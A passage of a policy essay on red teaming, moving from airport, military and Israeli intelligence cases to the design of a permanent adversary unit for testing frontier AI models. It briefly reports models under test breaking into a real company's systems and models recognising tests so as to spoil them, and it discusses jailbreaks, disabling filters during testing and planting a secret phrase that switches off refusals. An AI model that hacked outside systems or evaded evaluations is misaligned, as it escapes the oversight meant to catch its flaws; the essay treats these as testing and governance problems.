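Scripting was also most extensive in Millennium Challenge, which the Defense Science Board called "more demonstration than experiment". The exercise was scripted partly to fit the timetables of borrowed aircraft and troops. The Chinese manager who hinted that his red team should let the defenders win had no such reason. Advance warning doesn't fit neatly under any of the four points, but the FAA's order to alert its local offices determined the results almost as surely as a script would have.

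Organizations sometimes limited who could see the findings or the evidence behind them. TSA passed on the more flattering of its two sets of results, the Department of Homeland Security classified a key finding of the shoe tests as top secret, and Anthropic cut evidence from the public version of a METR assessment.

Motive is hard to prove, as the inquiry into Dzakovic's complaint showed. It is easier to check whether a report states each restriction and its probable effect. Joint Forces Command could defend many of its rulings individually, yet it later called the game its most realistic assessment so far.

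Other findings reached the right people, who did little about them. TSA had closed only one of nine flaws by 2018, and the FAA's penalties were too weak to force airlines to improve. Zenko says arbitration reduced the FAA's fines to almost nothing. He advises leaders not to commission a red team unless they care what it says, because ignoring one demoralises the staff.

### The case against permanence

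The longer a red team belongs to an organisation, the more it may come to think like everyone else there. Zenko argues that people who work together grow alike, and that a team too close to its host ends up trying to carry out the host's mission. But a team kept at a distance may be ignored. One Marine told Zenko that his team had been "like the children at the kids table", in a separate building where nobody listened to them.

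Zenko argues that "people shouldn't red team forever". He thinks members should serve briefly and return to ordinary work, partly because a permanent red teamer forgets what the organisation does. A permanent unit can follow this advice by rotating its members, as the British defence ministry's red team at Swindon does. That team also chooses its own subjects and turns away clients who will not use the results. Its head said that his best red teamer was a 20-year-old American student who worked there for a summer. She neither knew nor cared about ranks, and her comments led senior officials to change their plans for a defence white paper.

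Zenko's advice draws on wide experience, but interviews and selected cases cannot show how the same team would have done under a different arrangement. He acknowledges that consultants talk only about their successes. Another of his principles, "Red Team Just Enough, But No More", quoted in a review of the book (NDU Press, 2017), does not specify how much is enough. A reviewer in War on the Rocks, who had worked with the Marine Corps for nearly 30 years, thought that command culture deserved more emphasis.

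The advice may also suit some red teams better than others. In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, Zenko distinguishes teams that challenge an organisation's plans from teams that probe its buildings or networks, and says his later findings apply mainly to the first kind. A planner can learn to question assumptions on a short posting, but a hacker may need years to become good. The Pentagon's red teams suffered badly when their experts left.

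Permanent attackers can also become predictable, like the TSA testers who always used the same bag. The Defense Science Board similarly warned that a team playing the enemy can end up imitating its own side.

### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israeli military intelligence had a permanent office for dissent, but its leaders ignored the office before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The office was created after the 1973 war, in which Egypt and Syria caught Israel by surprise. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit to challenge the intelligence directorate's assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "on the contrary". According to Zenko, its members had to argue against the prevailing view, briefed generals and the prime minister's office, and lasted two or three years in the job.

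On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. The head of the office had warned four times in the preceding weeks that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent papers to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated his warning to the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He thought progress in Israel's relations with Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority would push Hamas to act, whereas the prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet.

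This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had strong reason to emphasise his foresight. In his published argument, he discussed Hamas's motives but did not predict the date or scale of the attack. A headline on the Israeli television report quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". Leaders who believed him might still have prepared for a much smaller attack.

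By 2023 the office still existed but was easy to overlook. Hanauer and Connell (2024) write in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. All Israel News, citing Army Radio, instead reports in *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* that it had two officers, who could review only the research division's assessments. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that the military had reduced the office's size and its commander's rank, and that the office had lost its relevance.

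More staff might not have helped. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any amount of resources could have persuaded the leadership, which also dismissed warnings from border sentries and a captured Hamas attack plan. No senior leader is known to have asked for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza until the early hours of 7 October. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, similarly conclude that dissenting assessments never had enough influence to change assumptions set by the prime minister's office.

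Having an official dissenter did not make dissent more common elsewhere in the directorate. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says that many people inside military intelligence warned of danger in 1973 and its chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Other analysts may have left dissent to the office assigned to it, but two wars are too few to establish this. An article in The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to test their assumptions, so that agencies do not depend on "lone designated contrarians".

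An office that must object to every assessment will object to correct and wrong ones alike, so its objection alone gives a leader no information. Only the argument behind the objection can inform the leader, and a busy general may stop reading the arguments. Technical testing is only partly comparable, because a red team that gets a dummy bomb onto an aircraft has a result that is harder to dismiss. Even so, the FAA's managers ignored such results for years.

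Israel has since begun to expand the office, extend its authority to the whole directorate and raise the rank of its head to brigadier general, according to All Israel News. The higher rank will get the office's warnings into more important meetings, but its head still cannot make anyone act on them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI models change much faster than a desert or a nuclear plant. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra that September. In the illustration, a standing team that had to relearn two-thirds of its target before each test would have 70 productive days, compared with 48 for the fresh teams. The share it has to relearn may actually be lower, because some attacks work across many models and a company may keep the same filters when it changes the model.

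A model can also be copied, so twelve teams could attack identical copies at once and finish in ten days. The standing team would need 120 days to run the same tests one after another, and the developer might have released a successor by then. Copying also allows an experiment that none of the eight cases included, in which a standing team and a fresh one attack the same system with equal time and access. At an airport, the second team would face screeners who might have learned from the first.

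Navy pilots learned by losing practice fights, but a model with fixed weights does not improve just by being attacked. Its developer has to change the model or the safeguards around it. The developer can then apply the improvement to every copy it controls, and the improvement is not lost when officers rotate out. It may still fail to carry over to the next model.

Some flaws have no known fix for a red team to verify. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs designed to make an image classifier fail, for more than a decade with little progress. They add that ordinary computing also has stubborn flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers respond by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and adding other layers of defence. AI therefore differs from other software in degree, but the difference affects how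 to interpret a red team's record. If testers report the same hole in an airport's security every year, managers are probably neglecting it, whereas a developer whose models keep being jailbroken may be trying hard and still not know how to prevent it.

The system under test may also work against the testers. Sinha and colleagues compare this with the threat from a disloyal employee. In 2025 they thought that misaligned systems posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. The following summer, models under test broke into a real company's systems. Unlike a fence, a model can sometimes detect that an exercise is under way. A screener who spots the test bag spoils the result at one checkpoint, but if a model has learned to recognise a team's tests, every copy of it could spoil them.

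## How a permanent adversary unit for frontier AI could be designed

European banks have to let red teams attack their live computer systems, under rules that cover who may attack, for how long and what happens to the findings. AI laws are much less specific about testing. The designers of a permanent adversary unit for frontier AI could borrow from the banking rules, but they would have to infer most of the rest of the design from the experience of airports, nuclear plants and armies.

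### What European banks already do

The EU calls the practice threat-led penetration testing, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. A few of the bank's staff form a control team, which runs the test and keeps it secret from the colleagues who defend the network. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks.

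If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login for an internal network, so they can test what lies behind the obstacle. A test manager from a public authority follows the whole exercise. The authority approves the plan of attack, and nobody can change the targets or timetable later without the test manager's agreement.

A bank may use its own employees as attackers if the authority approves, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal, so adding one consultant to the bank's own staff doesn't meet the requirement. Internal teams need at least three people who have each worked for the bank or its group's IT provider for a year. External teams need a manager with five years' experience, two more testers with two years each, and insurance that covers their own misconduct and negligence.

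The testers report within four weeks of the attack, and the two sides replay it together within ten weeks. Once the authority has accepted both sides' reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give each flaw's root cause, the staff responsible for fixing it, the expected repair date and the risk of not fixing it. At TSA, by contrast, some flaws had nobody in charge of them for months. But the bank rules set no deadline for the repairs and do not require the testers to check them.

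A bank's test takes 9 to 14 months and costs €150,000 to €500,000, according to *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, BAUER GROUP's own guide to the rules, and banks repeat it every three years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about three months apart, so several new models could come out during a single test of that length. The independence rules and deadlines are worth copying for AI, but the tests would have to be far more frequent.

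The bank system is also only partly permanent. The attackers may change with every test, but the authority keeps a standing team of test managers who collect the lessons from earlier tests.

### Who should host the unit and who should pay

Each possible host has a precedent.

| Host | Precedent | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government body | UK AISI, the Pentagon's test office | Can handle secrets and publish bad news | A minister can cut it at short notice |
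| Independent non-profit | METR | Can disagree with a developer in public | The developer can end its access |
| Industry-funded body | The nuclear industry's mock attackers | Steady money and practical knowledge | The companies under test influence it |
| Company unit | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team | Deepest access to the models | Managers can ignore it or stop a test |

The cases support creating the unit by statute as a public body, alongside companies' own red teams. The FAA's managers could ignore the agency's internal red team. The Pentagon's attacks on its own networks continued despite deep cuts to its test office, possibly because Congress had required them by law. A statute could likewise set the unit's duties and minimum budget, so that closing it would require a legislative vote.

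A levy on developers could fund the unit. Illinois already lets a state agency charge large AI developers for the cost of running its new safety law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Those fees pay for administration, but the same mechanism would also work for funding attacks on models. Developers would pay without choosing the attackers, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arose when a guard company supplied the mock attackers for nuclear plants.

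The head of the unit could serve a fixed term of, say, six years, and a minister would have to give the legislature written reasons for dismissing the head early. This protection would also make a poor head hard to remove. If a company hosts the unit, the head should report to a committee of the board, and the chief executive alone should not be able to dismiss the head or cut the unit's budget. No AI law requires these safeguards.

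### Access and ground rules

Evaluators such as AISI and METR currently negotiate access with each company. Standing ground rules, like those that let the Pentagon's teams attack all year, would spare evaluators from renegotiating for every model. The rules should cover models that a company uses internally before release, because some of the danger arises during that use. They should also cover old versions with their original safeguards, since attacking an old version again shows whether the attackers have improved.

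Giving the unit access all year would expose a developer's most valuable models to outsiders. The unit could reduce the risk by attacking copies on the developer's own computers and never taking the weights away.

Audit laws are a poor template for this kind of access. Under the Illinois law, auditors will be able to see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that developers may stop them from taking notes or removing material. An auditor can still check paperwork under those limits, but a red team that can't take notes will struggle to build up the knowledge that justifies making it permanent.

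Each round of testing should start with free play and then move to scripted tests, because testers who start with a list will mostly find what is on it. In free play, the attackers might target the account checks or a support contractor instead of the model. The scripted tests would repeat the same attacks on every model so that results can be compared from year to year. The bank rules allow one scenario to be based on an imagined future threat, and doing the same could help the unit keep up with new dangers.

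Even in free play, other people's systems must stay off limits, because models under test have already broken into real companies. Leg-ups would help testers with difficult targets. For example, if a filter stops every attack for three weeks, the developer could switch it off for the testers, who might then get a dangerous recipe from the model within an hour. The report would give both results so that readers could see how much depends on the filter.

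The developer will still refuse some moves, often for good reasons. The unit should log each refusal and grade its effect on the conclusions, as Van Riper did after Millennium Challenge. These entries are invented:

| Refused move | Developer's reason | What the unit can no longer judge | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick a support contractor by phone | The contractor's employer has not agreed | Whether an outsider could get staff access | Significant |
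| Attack from 1,000 accounts at once | It might slow the service for customers | Whether account checks can stop an organised group | Moderate |
| Attack the version that staff use | Researchers need it this month | Whether the internal safeguards work | Very significant |
| Start the Hindi tests on Thursday | No reviewer is available until Friday | Nothing, if the tests start on Friday | Minimal |

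The log would take time to keep and would not force a developer to agree to anything. But it would let a regulator see if a company had refused the same important test for three years.

### Who judges the results and who has to answer

A small panel of outside specialists could judge disputed results, since the developer has a reason to be lenient and the attackers, whose reputation depends on finding flaws, have a reason to be harsh. For example, a virologist could decide whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, without knowing which company's model produced it. Qualified people with security clearance are scarce, so the panel would cause delays. The unit could limit them by sending the panel only the disputed cases.

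The report should go to the developer's board and the regulator on the same day. Banks have eight weeks to produce a repair plan, but AI developers release models so often that two weeks would be more useful for a serious flaw. Missing the deadline should have an automatic consequence, such as publishing a summary, because the TSA faced no immediate consequence when it missed a legal deadline over the shoe tests.

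Fines alone may not be enough. Illinois can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue.

Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes a performance unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems. The Pentagon's "find, fix, verify" cycle is a good model for this. For AI, the unit should retest with new variants of the attack as well as the original, since AISI kept finding new jailbreaks when it retested GPT-5.6.

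A permanent adversary unit needs a separate rule for publishing its findings. Illinois will require developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. By contrast, New York's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours but exempts those reports from public records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

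The adversary unit could publish each report with only the security-sensitive details removed. The unit, not the developer, should make the cuts and state how many it made and what kind of information they cover. Each cut should have an expiry date, so that criticism does not stay hidden for years as Van Riper's did. The developer could appeal to the regulator if it thought a passage would help criminals.

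### People and memory

The unit could have a permanent core of perhaps 30 people, joined by outsiders who each serve for a year. The core would retain what the unit had learned, and the outsiders would bring new perspectives. Sandoz proposed a similar mix for military red teams. The unit would constantly have to train newcomers, and those who came from AI developers would have a conflict of interest. It could bar them from testing their former employer's systems for two years.

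The bank rules measure competence mainly by years of experience and previous assignments. This would work badly for AI, where few people have done the job for long. A practical examination like the one in the Army's resident regiment would be better. A candidate for the AI unit might have a week to break an old model with known flaws and write a report that another tester could follow. The unit would also need a manual that records failed attacks and why they failed, so that newcomers do not repeat them.

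Pay is a harder problem, because a government unit would have to compete with private companies for experts, as the Pentagon's red teams do. The statute could exempt the unit from civil service pay scales. Other officials might resent that, but without the exemption the unit might train people for two years and then lose them to the companies it tests.

Everything the unit learned would go into a library of working attacks, which thieves would want. Someone has already stolen a key from METR, a much less tempting target. The bank rules require testers to securely delete captured passwords and secret keys. The AI unit should do the same with secrets and dangerous answers, but it has to keep its methods. It could store them on computers with no internet connection and let each tester open only the part needed for the current job. This would slow the work down and prevent testers from browsing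 the whole library for ideas.

### What the law allows in late 2026

None of the main AI laws or proposals in Europe and the United States would create such a unit, though several include provisions it could build on.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it does about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Requires adversarial testing, which developers may do themselves |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Commits signatories to use outside evaluators, with exceptions |
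| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires developers to describe how they use third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Requires a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| US executive order | Signed in June 2026 | Sets up voluntary government access before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Would require yearly independent audits |

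The EU comes closest to giving an adversary unit legal power to test frontier models. Article 55 of its AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and other parts of the Act let the EU's AI Office evaluate such a model, appoint independent experts and request access. Britain's AISI has no such power. The code of practice, a guide to complying with the Act, calls for outside evaluation but lets developers skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

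Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the audit checks compliance with the law, including whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer could pass even if a well-known jailbreak still worked on its model, so the audit can't replace red teaming.

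Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect a small pool at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, the government would license audit organisations subject to conflict-of-interest rules, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, and GAO would monitor whether there were enough of them. AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's audit provisions but wanted changes, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

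New York's AI regulators are too small to run a red team soon. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). CAISI would be a more realistic American host because it already has technical staff and voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

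Independent testers also need a safe harbour, a promise that a developer will not sue them or close their accounts for attacking its model in good faith. Sinha and colleagues proposed such legal protection, and the EU code commits signatories not to retaliate against outside evaluators who meet certain conditions.

But a developer can waive only its own claims. If a tester's AI agent strays into a hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue and a prosecutor can bring charges. The American order of June 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). A statute could protect testers who stay within written ground rules, and the unit could carry insurance for accidents, as the bank rules already require of external testers.

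### Objections on cost, secrecy and state power

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. A unit of 40 people, the number the NRC's staff once estimated for a government force of mock attackers, would cost $20 million a year if each person cost $500,000 with overheads. Split equally among five developers, that is $4 million each, less than 1 per cent of revenue for any company big enough to meet Illinois's definition of a large developer. Computing time would add to this, perhaps a great deal, unless developers had to provide it free. The time a company's engineers spend answering the testers' questions may be the larger expense.

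A related worry is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is therefore the right starting point. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against a red team, which can change its attacks quickly and without new legislation. Transparency also depends on the developer knowing about its own flaws.

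Secrecy is harder because the unit would hold working attacks on every leading model, and one theft could do more harm than a year of testing prevented. Splitting up this library of attacks and deleting those that no longer work on any deployed model would limit the damage but leave the unit with less to reuse. If a government could not protect the library, it would do better to leave the attacks with each developer and keep only descriptions of them.

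Governments may also abuse the unit. Intelligence officers might want to keep a jailbreak secret to use themselves. The executive order already puts the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, in charge of classified benchmarks for AI models (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The unit's statute should therefore require the unit to tell the developer about every flaw promptly, with no exceptions for intelligence work.

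A minister might also use a bad result as an excuse to block a company they disliked. This is a practical concern because Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

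One protection is to separate testing from punishment. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising a bank while they are testing it, mainly so that the bank treats the test as a chance to learn. An AI unit could similarly report its findings and let a regulator decide whether to block a model, and the company could challenge the regulator's orders in court. The unit would then have no power to act on its findings, as was true of the FAA's red team, and the deadlines and automatic publication would have to make up for that lack of power.

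### How to test the unit itself

A permanent adversary unit should have to show that it is worth keeping, and one way to test it is to plant flaws for it to find. A developer would make a test copy of a model, never released to customers, and an outside referee would add weaknesses to it. For instance, a filter might not cover one language, or a secret phrase might switch off the model's refusals. The unit would not know how many flaws there were or whether a particular copy had any.

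The results would also give a rough estimate of what the unit misses. Suppose the referee plants 10 flaws, and the unit finds 6 of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the unit has found about 60 per cent of the real flaws. That implies there are about 20 in total, 8 of which are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, so people who did not design the unit's training should choose which flaws to plant.

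Testing whether permanence helps would require the standing unit to compete with fresh teams on identical copies of a model. All teams would get equal time, computing power and access, and the developer would freeze the safeguards until every team had finished. Judges would not know which team had submitted which attack.

Comparing three teams would be more informative than comparing two: the standing unit, a new team without the unit's manual and attack library, and a new team with both. If the team with these materials performs as well as the unit, the unit's advantage comes from good records. If the unit still does better, experience probably matters too, provided that the teams started with similar skill. The organisers could make that more likely by recruiting all the testers from one pool and assigning them to teams at random. They could then wait a year for the standing unit to gain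 experience before running the comparison.

The judges should compare how long each team took to find its first universal jailbreak, how many planted flaws it found, and which real flaws only that team found. A few months later, they should check how many of the flaws the developer has fixed. Some trials should last ten days and others sixty, to show to what extent longer access can substitute for a permanent unit.

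A single win would be weak evidence that the standing unit is better than a fresh team. If the two were equally good and every trial had a winner, the unit would win at least 10 of 12 trials only about 2 per cent of the time, so a record like that would be fairly strong evidence. Twelve trials would take a few years and a lot of money. Before the trials begin, the funders should write down what they will do if the unit loses. If a fresh team with the library does just as well, the funders could keep the library and a few people to maintain it, and spend the rest of the budget on new attackers for each test.
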